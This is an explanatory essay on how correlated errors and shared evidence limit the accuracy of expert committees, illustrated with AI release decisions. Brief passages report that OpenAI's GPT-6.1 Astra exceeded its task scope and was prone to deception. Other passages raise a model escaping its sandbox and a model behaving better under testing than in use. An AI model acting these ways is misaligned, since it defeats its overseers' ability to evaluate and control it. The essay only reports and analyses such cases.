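# Correlated expert advice and the value of committees in AI governance and safety decisions

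## What a committee is supposed to gain over a single expert

A company or government deciding whether a new AI model is safe enough to release can ask one expert or a committee. A committee is slower and costs more, but the main argument for it is that it is more accurate. Different experts make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out in a vote or an average. They cancel only to the extent that they are independent. Experts who read the same briefing, come from the same circles or follow one another may make the same mistakes, and a vote can't remove an error that the whole panel shares. Researchers in statistics, political theory and psychology study how much accuracy a panel loses when its members' errors are correlated.

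OpenAI twice faced the question of whether to release a model in September 2026. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's risk framework and needed stronger safeguards. At the end of the month, it dropped the planned October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Suppose OpenAI had put the question to nine outside experts, each of whom gets such questions right 70% of the time. How often would the majority be right?

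### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard answer goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who applied probability theory to majority votes in an essay of 1785. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with exactly one correct answer, on which an odd number of people vote. It has two premises:

- Competence. Each member has the same probability p of judging the question correctly, and p is greater than one half.
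- Independence. One member's being right or wrong tells nothing about whether another member is right or wrong.

If both premises hold, a larger panel is more likely than a smaller one to reach the right majority verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows. Berend and Sapir credit the first proof to Laplace (1812) in *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem*.

With three members and p = 0.7, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to pick the two, each with probability 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147, and together these make 0.441. The total is 0.784, so the majority is right 78% of the time. The same counting for any odd panel size n gives a binomial sum:

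P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. For the nine-member panel the terms run from five members right to all nine:

126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴ + 84 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3³ + 36 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3² + 9 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3 + 0.7⁹
= 0.1715 + 0.2668 + 0.2668 + 0.1557 + 0.0404 = 0.9012

A five-member panel is right 84% of the time and the nine-member panel 90%, compared with 70% for the average member. The aggregation gain, which is the panel's accuracy minus the average member's, is therefore 20 percentage points for nine members.

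Adding members to a panel improves its verdicts because the newcomers are more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one. Two people added to an odd-sized panel can change the verdict only if the existing vote has a margin of one and both vote against it. In a vote that close, the other votes cancel out, so the verdict is right with probability 0.7, the same as a single member's. The newcomers then turn a wrong verdict into a right one with probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147, and a right verdict into a wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063. The first probability is larger as long as each member is right more than half the time. Close votes become rarer as the panel grows, so each further pair adds less: going from three members to five adds about 5 percentage points of accuracy, and going from seven to nine adds fewer than 3.

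If each member is right less than half the time, the majority gets worse with every added pair of members and approaches certain error. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) include this case in their statement of the theorem in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*. Nine independent members who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 10% of the time. If each member is right just over half the time, adding members improves the majority very slowly. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time reach a correct majority with probability 0.737, which is lower than the probability for three members who are each right 70% of the time. An expert panel rarely has more than a few dozen members, so nearly all of its accuracy has to come from members whose own judgments are already well above chance.

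Release decisions often have more than two options, such as releasing a model, releasing it only to vetted users, or withholding it. List and Goodin extended the theorem to such decisions, where the option with the most votes wins. Each member need only be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, even if that probability is below one half. Small panels gain less than large ones. If each member picks the right option of three with probability 0.5 and the wrong ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the right option comes first without a tie 66% of the time with eleven members and 94% of the time with 51.

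### Averaging estimates

Panels also estimate quantities, such as the share of attacks a safeguard will stop. Suppose each member's estimate equals the truth plus a random error with variance σ². If the errors of n members are independent, the variance of their sum is nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so the error variance of the average is σ²/n. The typical error therefore shrinks by a factor of √n. If members typically miss by 12 percentage points, the average of nine estimates typically misses by 4.

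The best-known illustration comes from a cattle fair Francis Galton visited in 1906, where visitors guessed the slaughtering weight of an ox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reports that the median guess was within 0.8% of the actual weight.

Averaging reduces random error but not a bias that all members share. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, random error and a constant bias, meaning a steady tendency to guess too high or too low. If all nine members also overrate safeguards by 5 points, a single member's typical error is √(12² + 5²) = 13 points and the panel's is √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4. Adding more members would bring the panel's typical error closer to 5 points, but never below it.

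Averaging two estimates gives a smaller error than the two judges make on average if the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, and the same error otherwise. Suppose a safeguard will in fact stop 60% of attacks, and two experts say 50% and 80%. They miss by 10 and 20 points, or 15 on average, while their average of 65% misses by only 5. If they had said 70% and 80%, their average would miss by 15, and so would the experts on average. However, the experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* found that participants commonly believed an average would be no more accurate than the average judge.

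### What independence means

Independent panellists can still agree often, because competent people are often right. Two independent members with 70% competence are both right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they give the same answer 58% of the time. Independence therefore means that, given the true answer, knowing whether one member is right does not help predict whether another is.

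Suppose the model is unsafe and one panellist has wrongly called it safe. If a second panellist still has a 30% chance of making the same mistake, their judgements are independent. If that chance has risen to 50%, their errors are correlated, and the 90% figure for nine members no longer follows.

A further reason to fix the truth is that one answer may be easier to recognise than the other. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* points out that guilt can be easier to detect than innocence, or the reverse. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*, Condorcet implicitly assumed that each person is equally likely to convict the innocent and to free the guilty. On a safety panel the corresponding errors are holding back a safe model and releasing an unsafe one, and there is little reason to expect them to be equally common. If members recognise a safe model 90%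 of the time but an unsafe one only 50% of the time, and half of all models are unsafe, each member is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of nine is then right on 99.9% of the safe models but still only 50% of the unsafe ones. Its overall accuracy is about 75%, compared with 90% if each member were right 70% of the time on both kinds of model. For the theorem to hold, competence has to exceed one half for safe models and for unsafe models separately.

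Separate rooms and secret ballots stop one vote from influencing another, but they don't guarantee independence, because anything that affects several members at once can still make their errors coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared methods and concepts, and even noise or heat in the room. Independence is much easier to defend if we hold all of these fixed along with the truth, but *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) shows that the members' competence then becomes hard to justify. Once the particular evidence is part of the problem, nobody can tell whether the members are competent on it without knowing whether the evidence is misleading, and that normally requires knowing the answer already. If we hold only the truth fixed, 70% accuracy remains meaningful as a record over many questions. Errors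 from a common source then count as correlation, which lowers the effective number of judgements (the number of independent members who would carry as much information). Common evidence can also limit a panel's accuracy, however large the panel becomes.

### Better than whom?

"Committees are wiser than individuals" can mean that a committee beats its average member, its best member, or a smaller committee. Each of these claims needs different support. The table gives the probability of a correct judgement for several panels with independent members.

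| Competence of the members | Average member | Best member | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.901 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.733 | 0.80 | 0.826 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.788 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.792 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.972 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.943 |

The safest claim is that a committee outperforms its average member. In *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem*, Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2000) proved that the majority of an odd-sized panel of three or more is more likely to be right than a member picked at random, provided that the members are independent and each is more likely right than wrong. The result holds however much the members differ in accuracy.

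A committee can do worse than its best member, as it does in the third and fourth rows. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) traces the idea of simply following the most knowledgeable person to Socrates. That person is hard to identify beforehand, especially on questions about new AI systems, where few past answers exist to score anyone against. Grofman and colleagues report a way to estimate competence without an answer key, by counting how often each member sides with the majority, but the method assumes independent voters and would give higher scores to people who share the common error. The best member also has to be very good to justify ignoring the others. If eight members of the nine-member panel are right 70% of the time, the ninth must be right more than 93% of the time before following that person alone beats the vote.

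When members' competences are known, a committee can give more weight to its more competent members instead of following one person or taking a simple majority. If members are independent and the two answers start out equally likely, the most accurate rule gives each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right. A member at 0.9 gets a weight of about 2.2 and a member at 0.6 about 0.4. In the panel of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the two weaker members together cannot outvote the strong one, so the rule amounts to following the expert.

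A larger committee can be less accurate than a smaller one. In the last two rows, adding two weaker members to three strong ones lowers accuracy from 0.972 to 0.943, although both newcomers are better than chance. Berend and Sapir proved that size helps when members are chosen at random. For the five people in the last row, a randomly chosen member is right with probability 0.78 and a randomly chosen committee of three with probability 0.886, compared with 0.943 for all five. That result does not apply when a panel is filled in order of ability, because each new seat goes to a weaker candidate.

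### Questions of fact and questions of value

All of this assumes there is a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Dietrich describes two cases where this assumption is natural. The group may be judging whether a factual claim is true, or it may be choosing between actions when everyone shares a goal and the only doubt is which action achieves it.

Many questions in AI governance have factual answers, even if nobody knows them yet. Examples are whether a safeguard will hold against a determined attacker, and whether a model can get out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which its developers test it. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold depends on whether a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The wording of such questions can affect how well a panel answers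 them. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that if one option is far more specific than the other, people will usually fail to recognise it when it is true. A panel asked whether a safeguard will fail in one particular way within one particular month may therefore do worse than chance when the safeguard does fail that way in that month.

Whether a model is "safe enough to release" depends partly on a matter of fact, how likely it is to cause serious harm, and partly on value judgments about how much risk the public should bear in return for the benefits and who may impose that risk. Philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have correct answers, and if they don't, the jury theorem does not apply to them. A vote may still be the right way to settle them, but the reason would then be fairness. List and Goodin distinguish the view that voting is good because it tends to find the correct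 answer from the view that a fair procedure is what makes an outcome right.

The dispute over GPT-6.1 Astra raised both a technical question and a question about who should decide. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception than earlier models. Nine independent experts could check those findings, and the arithmetic above would apply to their verdict. Jackson agreed with the decision to scrap the model but objected that a private company should not make that decision. Adding experts to a technical panel, however accurate they were, would not settle that objection.

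## How correlation lowers the effective number of judgements

The nine-member panel's typical error of 4 points and its majority's 90% accuracy both hold only if the members' errors are independent. For averages, the loss from correlation depends on a single number, the error correlation ρ, and can be calculated with a short formula. The loss is harder to calculate for majority votes, because two panels with the same competence and the same ρ can differ widely in accuracy.

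### Averaging correlated estimates

Suppose each of n members makes an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors then consists of n separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of members:

Variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n², as for independent members, gives:

Variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

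With ρ = 0 this is the familiar σ²/n. To find the effective number of judgements, we ask how many independent members would have an average with the same variance. If m is that number, σ²/m must equal the expression above, which gives:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As the panel grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. This limit exists because each member's error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and averaging shrinks only the private part. The table gives the results for nine members who each typically miss by 12 points.

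| ρ | Effective number of judgements | Ceiling for a panel of any size | Typical error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | none | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 12.0 |

The effective number of judgements falls fastest when correlation first rises above zero. A ρ of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a meeting, already reduces nine judgements to an effective five. At ρ = 0.4, doubling the panel from nine to 18 members raises the effective number only from 2.1 to 2.3.

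Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this equivalence for a decision-maker who consults several experts, and noted that the ceilings tend to be low. Survey statisticians already knew the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ as the "design effect". According to the UN Statistics Division, Leslie Kish coined that term in 1965 for the ratio of an estimate's variance under a complex sample to its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Lynn and Gabler give Kish's version for clustered surveys, where n is the number of interviews per cluster. Neighbours resemble one another, so a pollster learns less from nine interviews in one village than from one interview in each of nine villages. A committee drawn entirely from one professional circle has the same problem.

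Errors are usually more closely correlated between some pairs of members than others. If all members are about equally accurate, the formula still holds with the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose a panel has three members from each of three institutions, with a correlation of 0.6 between colleagues and 0.1 between everyone else. The average correlation is 0.225, and the panel is worth 3.2 independent judgements. Nine people from nine institutions, all correlated at 0.1, would be worth 5.

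A less accurate new member can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a committee has two members who typically miss by 12 points and whose errors correlate at 0.6. Adding a third who typically misses by only 10 points, but whose errors correlate at 0.6 with both of theirs, gives an average that typically misses by 9.7 points. Instead adding someone who typically misses by 14 points, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, lowers that to 8.5. Hogarth made the general point in 1978 that a new expert who lowers the panel's average correlation can be worth more than the most accurate expert available, as Broomell and Budescu (2009) recount in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*

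### Why ρ does not fix a majority's accuracy

For votes, ρ compares how often two members are both right with how often they would both be right if they were independent:

ρ = [P(both right) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, two members are both right on 57.4% of questions, compared with 49% if their judgements were independent. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 58% of the time instead of 30%. Several quite different situations produce these figures.

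Suppose that on 40% of questions all nine members copy a single judgement, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the remaining questions they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.901 = 0.82. As the panel grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on the independent questions but stays at 70% on the copied ones, so its overall accuracy approaches 0.28 + 0.6 = 0.88.

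Suppose instead that no member copies another, but a quarter of the questions come with misleading evidence. Each member is right 20% of the time on those questions and 13/15 of the time (about 87%) on the rest, so overall competence is again 70%. Their errors are concentrated on the same questions, which makes ρ 0.397. A majority of nine is right on 2.0% of the misleading questions and 99.7% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 0.25 × 0.020 + 0.75 × 0.997 = 0.75. A larger panel would be even more likely to get the misleading questions wrong. Accuracy is already 75% with five members, and that is also the limit as the panel grows.

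A third route to the same correlation is an opinion leader, someone outside the panel whose view members sometimes adopt. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each member separately follows the leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the members, then ρ = π², so a correlation of 0.4 means that each member follows the leader 63% of the time. A majority of nine is then right 72% of the time, and as the panel grows this falls towards 70%, the leader's own accuracy. The leader influences every verdict, whereas when the members all copy together on 40% of questions, the other 60% of verdicts are free of the common source.

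A panel can do worse than its average member at an even lower correlation. If members are right 45% of the time on half the questions and 95% of the time on the other half, they are again right 70% of the time overall, with ρ = 0.30. The majority is now more likely to be wrong than right on the first half of the questions.

| Why the errors coincide | ρ | Majority of nine | Limit for a very large panel |
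|---|---|---|---|
| They don't (independent members) | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| All copy one judgement on 40% of questions | 0.40 | 82% | 88% |
| A quarter of questions mislead everyone badly | 0.40 | 75% | 75% |
| Each member follows a leader 63% of the time | 0.40 | 72% | 70% |
| Half of the questions mislead everyone slightly | 0.30 | 69% | 50% |

The effective number is 2.1 in all three rows with ρ = 0.40, so it can't predict how often a majority is right. It determines how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question. A majority fails when that share drops below one half, which can happen often or rarely with the same amount of variation.

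Who talks to whom also affects the correlation. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, simulated voters who repeatedly adopt or oppose the views of their contacts, under the influence of a few leaders who never change their minds. Networks with a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities. Networks in which people mostly dealt with those near them kept a larger effective number of judgements.

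### Jury theorems for correlated votes

In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a guarantee that needs only the members' average competence and the average correlation between their votes. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state it as a lower bound on the majority's accuracy. For members of equal competence p > ½, it can be written in terms of the effective number m:

P(majority right) ≥ (p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m]

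If the average correlation shrinks to zero as the panel grows, m increases without limit and the bound approaches 1, so Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds under weak dependence. For small panels the bound is loose. With nine independent members who are each right 70% of the time, it guarantees a panel accuracy of only 63%, while the actual accuracy is 90%.

If ρ stays fixed as the panel grows, m approaches 1/ρ. For the bound to guarantee that a very large panel is more accurate than a single member, ρ must then be below (p − ½)²/p², which is about 0.08 for members who are right 70% of the time. The opinion-leader case shows that this demanding condition can't be relaxed without knowing more about the panel. If such members follow the leader more than two-sevenths of the time, a wrong leader pulls the average member's accuracy below one half, and a very large panel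 is only as accurate as the leader. This threshold corresponds to ρ = 4/49, the same value the bound gives.

Competence and pairwise correlation do not determine how often three, four or all nine members are wrong together. In *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, Kaniovski (2008) proved two theorems for equally competent and equally correlated members, each with a different assumption about these joint errors. If the votes have no dependence beyond the pairwise correlations, positive correlation lowers a competent panel's accuracy and negative correlation raises it. Adding members to a positively correlated panel can then lower its accuracy until the panel passes a certain size, after which more members help.

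Kaniovski's other theorem assumes that the probabilities of the various voting patterns stay as close as possible to those of independent voters. Correlation then doesn't change how often a simple majority is right. Positive correlation still makes unanimous errors more common, but narrow defeats for the right answer become rarer by the same amount. The result fails if the panel needs more than a simple majority or if its members differ in competence. For three members who are each right 75% of the time, with ρ = 0.2, the majority is right 79% of the time under the first theorem's assumptions and 84% under this one's, the same as for independent members. For large panels, both theorems cover only weak correlations.

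Kaniovski also calculated the lowest and highest accuracy a majority vote can have for a given competence and correlation. For those three members it ranges from 70% to 90%, so the vote can be less accurate than one member deciding alone. For nine members at 70% with ρ = 0.4, the range is 50% to 90%. In the worst pattern, all nine are right on about 50% of questions, exactly four on 45%, and nobody on 5%. Most of the panel's errors then come from falling one vote short, while its unanimous correct verdicts have more votes than a majority needs. In the best pattern, all nine are right on 45% of questions, exactly five on 45%, and nobody on 10%. Real panels are unlikely to divide so neatly, but nobody can rule out an inaccurate majority vote from competence and ρ alone.

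Negatively correlated members can outperform independent ones because they tend to be wrong on different questions, where the others can outvote them. Arrhenius and Markström describe an extreme case in which a bare majority, drawn at random for each question, is always right. In a panel of nine, five members are right each time, so each member is right only 56% of the time but the vote is never wrong. Nine independent members with the same accuracy would produce a correct majority 63% of the time. Negative correlation also helps in the formula for averages, where nine estimates at ρ = −0.05 are equivalent to 15 independent ones.

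This advantage is strictly limited because a variance can't be negative. The correlation among n equally correlated members therefore can't fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.125 for a panel of nine and closer to zero for larger panels. Kaniovski explains the intuition using votes. If one juror is right whenever another is wrong, a third has to agree with one of them. Someone choosing a panel can therefore expect to gain much more from reducing a positive correlation than from looking for a negative one.

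### When one expert beats the panel

When the other members' judgements are correlated, a single expert needs less accuracy to beat the committee's vote. With eight independent colleagues, each right 70% of the time, the expert's threshold is 93%. If the eight all give the same copied answer on 40% of questions, the threshold falls to 83%. If a quarter of the questions mislead the eight in the way described above but do not mislead the ninth, it falls to 76%.

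Lundberg (2017), in *The Importance of Expertise in Group Decisions*, proved that whenever one member is more accurate than the others, there is some panel size and some pattern of correlation for which the majority is right less often than that member alone. In the simplest case, eight members who are each right 70% of the time always vote together, so they outvote a ninth member, who is right 90% of the time, whenever they disagree. Simple majority voting builds in correlation neglect because it counts the eight members' single judgement eight times.

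Extra members can also add nothing even when they don't vote as a bloc. Suppose the questions are laid out in a row, and each member is right on an unbroken stretch covering 70% of them, with each stretch starting slightly further along than the last. No two members are right on the same set of questions, but the middle member is in the majority on every vote, so the panel is right on exactly 70% of the questions however many members it has.

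These failures depend on the members counting votes as if the votes were independent. Lundberg also considered a group that knows exactly how its members' judgements are correlated and draws the right conclusion from the whole pattern. If the two answers start out equally likely and are equally easy to recognise, such a group believes the wrong answer no more often than its best member would. If one member is right 90% of the time, the group's chance of a false belief is at most 10%, whatever its size. The chance that the evidence leaves the group undecided is at most a further 20%.

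A majority vote can be far less accurate than a method that uses known correlations between the judgements. In one of Lundberg's examples, three people are each right half the time, but the number who are right is always either one or three. Anyone who knows this can identify the right answer because it always gets an odd number of votes. A majority vote is right only when all three people are, which happens 25% of the time. Real committees almost never know their correlations this precisely, and Lundberg advises a cautious authority to delegate important decisions to experts. That advice helps only if the authority can tell in advance who the experts are.

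### Correlated opinions and correlated errors

The ρ in these formulas is the correlation between experts' errors, and measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Experts' opinions also correlate because they respond to the same facts. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) gives the example of a volcano, where every forecast of the eruption's volume in cubic metres will be a large number and every forecast of the lava dome's weekly growth in metres will be a small one. Different experts' forecasts will therefore correlate strongly even if their errors are uncorrelated.

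Suppose nine experts estimate what share of attacks each of many safeguards will stop. The true shares vary with a standard deviation of 24 points, and each expert's errors have a standard deviation of 12 points and no connection with the truth. The correlation between two experts' estimates is:

(24² + ρ × 12²) / (24² + 12²)

If the nine experts' errors are independent, their estimates still correlate at 0.80. An observer who mistook that for the correlation between their errors would conclude that the panel is equivalent to 1.2 independent judgements instead of nine. If the errors correlate at 0.4, the estimates correlate at 0.88 and the panel is equivalent to 2.1 independent judgements. To tell these cases apart without the true values, an observer would have to distinguish 0.80 from 0.88 and know what correlation to expect from independent experts.

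### How correlated human experts are

Experts' opinions usually correlate strongly. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its number of advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. These figures describe agreement between experts, so they can't go directly into the formula for the effective number.

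Broomell and Budescu explain the agreement by modelling each opinion as a weighted average of several cues, such as medical test results or economic indicators, plus random noise. Opinions correlate more when there are more cues, when the cues correlate with one another, and when the experts weight them alike. They correlate less when each expert relies heavily on a few cues or judges inconsistently. The correlation between the cues has the largest effect over most of the realistic range.

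Under their formula, experts' opinions can correlate strongly even when the experts disagree about what matters. Suppose two experts see the same eight cues, which correlate at 0.5. Each ranks the cues by importance, weights them accordingly, and adds noise with a ninth of the variance that the cues contribute. The experts' opinions correlate at 0.90 if their rankings are identical and still at 0.87 if the rankings are completely unrelated. If each expert instead saw only four of the cues, with no overlap, and weighted them equally, the correlation would fall to 0.72, or to zero if the cues were uncorrelated. Giving people different information therefore reduces the correlation much more than recruiting people with different theories, at least when opinions form in this way.

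Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball players, who estimated the worth of unnamed professionals from four or five statistics. They divided the players into four groups and chose statistics that correlated with one another to different degrees. The model predicted average correlations between judges of 0.60, 0.72, 0.85 and 0.92, and the observed values were 0.61, 0.66, 0.77 and 0.88.

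Expertise explains only part of these figures, because the players shared errors as well as knowledge. Accurate judges have to agree to some extent. The players' estimates correlated with the true values at 0.66 on average, and if that were the only thing connecting two players, their estimates would correlate at about 0.66², or 0.44. Removing the part that the truth accounts for leaves correlations of very roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Shared errors are to be expected among people working from the same few statistics.

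Cooke's analysis covers 40 panels, in which 698 experts estimated 586 quantities from their own fields whose true values were known or later became known. For each quantity, an expert gave a median and a range they considered 90% likely to contain the true value. Cooke recorded where the true value fell in each expert's distribution. The average correlation in these positions between experts on the same panel was 0.39.

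If we treat that figure as ρ, a panel of nine is equivalent to 2.2 independent judgements, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.6. The conversion is rough because Cooke's correlation concerns positions within probability distributions, while the formula concerns errors in the estimates themselves. The experts were much less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the true value, so panel members may make similar best guesses but still differ usefully about how uncertain those guesses are.

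Cooke also found that more dependent panels, those whose members' medians tended to lie on the same side of the truth, had lower statistical accuracy on average. Statistical accuracy measures whether true values fall inside and outside an expert's stated ranges as often as they should. However, averaging the members' medians produced smaller percentage errors in these panels. Larger panels had better statistical accuracy but bigger percentage errors. None of these relationships was strong, and the panels dealt with very different subjects, so the findings don't establish that agreement caused either result.

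The σ²/n formula also assumes that errors have a finite variance. If very large errors are common enough to break that assumption, averaging may bring little benefit even when the experts are independent. A few forecasts missed by huge factors, one by eight orders of magnitude, and the average percentage error kept rising as Cooke added more forecasts. On these panels, the average of the experts' medians was barely more accurate than the median of an expert picked at random. Taking the median of the experts' combined probability distributions did far better in an earlier comparison that Cooke reports, so the poor result came partly from averaging point estimates.

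*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined 45 datasets held at Delft University of Technology, on subjects from dams to volcanoes. Correlations between different experts were more common than correlations among one expert's own judgements. In the datasets where experts were correlated with one another, statistical models that accounted for this forecast better than models that assumed independence. However, Experts in Uncertainty, a European research network on expert judgement, reports that an earlier test on Delft data found less dependence than people had supposed, and that in two worked examples a model of the dependence did worse than giving more weight to experts with better records.

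## Shared evidence and common briefings

Nine experts who never meet can still make the same mistake if they work from the same test results. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, showed that as a panel with shared evidence grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth, which is usually below 1.

### From the truth to the evidence to the votes

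Condorcet's theorem suits a panel in which each new member brings new evidence, such as witnesses who each saw a crime from a different window. In a court jury, however, all jurors hear the same testimony and the law forbids them to use anything else, so a twelfth juror adds another interpretation but no new evidence. Dietrich and List argue that many committees and expert panels are like juries in this respect.

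In their model, the truth produces a body of evidence and the evidence produces the votes, each with some randomness. An unsafe AI model will usually fail its safety tests but may happen to pass them, and members can misread the evidence. The truth affects the votes only through the evidence, so if a safe model and an unsafe one had identical test results, a panel would be just as likely to approve one as the other.

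To separate the two kinds of error, Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who reads the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the truth. Misleading evidence is evidence that would lead even this observer to the wrong answer. Their example is an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to a crime scene. They then replace Condorcet's two premises with these:

- Competence. Whatever the evidence, each member is more likely than not to read it as the ideal observer would.
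- Independence. Once the evidence is fixed, one member's reading tells nothing about another's.

Suppose the evidence points to the right answer 90% of the time and each member reads it correctly 75% of the time. A member can reach the right answer by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence, so each member's competence is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, the same as on the original nine-member panel.

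Even if the members sit in separate rooms, their errors are now correlated. Suppose the AI model is unsafe and one member has called it safe. This raises the probability that the evidence is misleading from 10% to 25%, which raises a second member's chance of making the same mistake from 30% to 37.5%. If ten members have made the mistake, the evidence is almost certainly misleading, and the eleventh has a 75% chance of making it too.

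### Why more members can't repair the evidence

Let q be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and let W be the probability that a majority reads it as the ideal observer would. If members read good and misleading evidence equally well, then:

P(majority right) = q × W + (1 − q) × (1 − W)

For any fixed body of evidence, the members vote independently, and each is more likely than not to match the ideal reading. These are the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, with the ideal reading in place of the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of members who match the ideal reading settles at a value above one half as the panel grows, so W approaches 1. This holds for every possible body of evidence, so it also holds on average over all of them. The first term of the formula therefore approaches q, and the second approaches zero.

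For the nine-member panel in the example, W is 0.951, so the majority is right with probability 0.9 × 0.951 + 0.1 × 0.049 = 0.861. The table compares this panel with one whose members are also right 70% of the time but judge independently.

| Members | Same evidence | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| 9 | 86.1% | 90.1% |
| 25 | 89.7% | 98.3% |
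| 101 | 90.0% | over 99.9% |

Small panels lose little from sharing evidence. With nine members, it reduces the gain from aggregation from 20 percentage points to 16. Two members are both right 51.25% of the time, so the correlation between them, ρ, is (0.5125 − 0.49)/0.21, or about 0.11. Even with a correlation that low, no panel can exceed 90% accuracy. A panel of 25 nearly reaches that limit, and adding another 76 members would raise its accuracy by only 0.3 points.

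When the evidence is misleading, the majority of a nine-member committee is right only 5% of the time, compared with 25% for a single member, because voting cancels out individual misreadings, including those that happen to lead to the right answer.

Better evidence can therefore improve a committee's accuracy more than any number of extra members. If the evidence pointed the right way 95% of the time, nine members who read it no better than before would be right 91% of the time. Better readers also help, but they reduce the committee's advantage over its average member. If each member read the original evidence correctly 90% of the time, the panel of nine would be right 90% of the time and its average member 82%, a gain of only 8 points. If all members read the evidence perfectly, they would give the same answer, so nine would be no more accurate than one.

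Evidence may also mislead more often in one direction than the other, so Dietrich and List use a separate probability for each possible truth. Suppose safety tests give the correct result for 98% of safe models but only 82% of unsafe ones. A nine-member committee would then correctly judge 93% of safe models and 79% of unsafe ones, and adding members could not raise the second figure above 82%.

These ceilings are strict only if members read misleading evidence as reliably as good evidence. If misleading evidence is confusing, members will often misread it and be right by accident, so a small panel can be more accurate than a very large one. In either case, even a unanimous vote can't establish more than the evidence supports.

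A panel can get past the ceiling if each new member collects new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on one patient. Their accuracy would approach certainty if the tests were independent, but something in the patient's physiology could make all of them unreliable. Similarly, nine laboratories could each run a new test on an AI model and all be wrong if the model behaved better during testing than in use.

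### Four kinds of independence

Panellists share more than evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe a government that asks several economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists don't communicate, but they all see bank balance sheets that look healthier than they are, and they may all make the same wrong assumptions about the credit market.

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) apply a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If several things correlate without influencing one another, they have common causes, and the correlation disappears once we hold those causes fixed. Whether opinions are independent therefore depends on what we hold fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four kinds of independence on this basis and prove when each holds, assuming throughout that no member's opinion influences another's.

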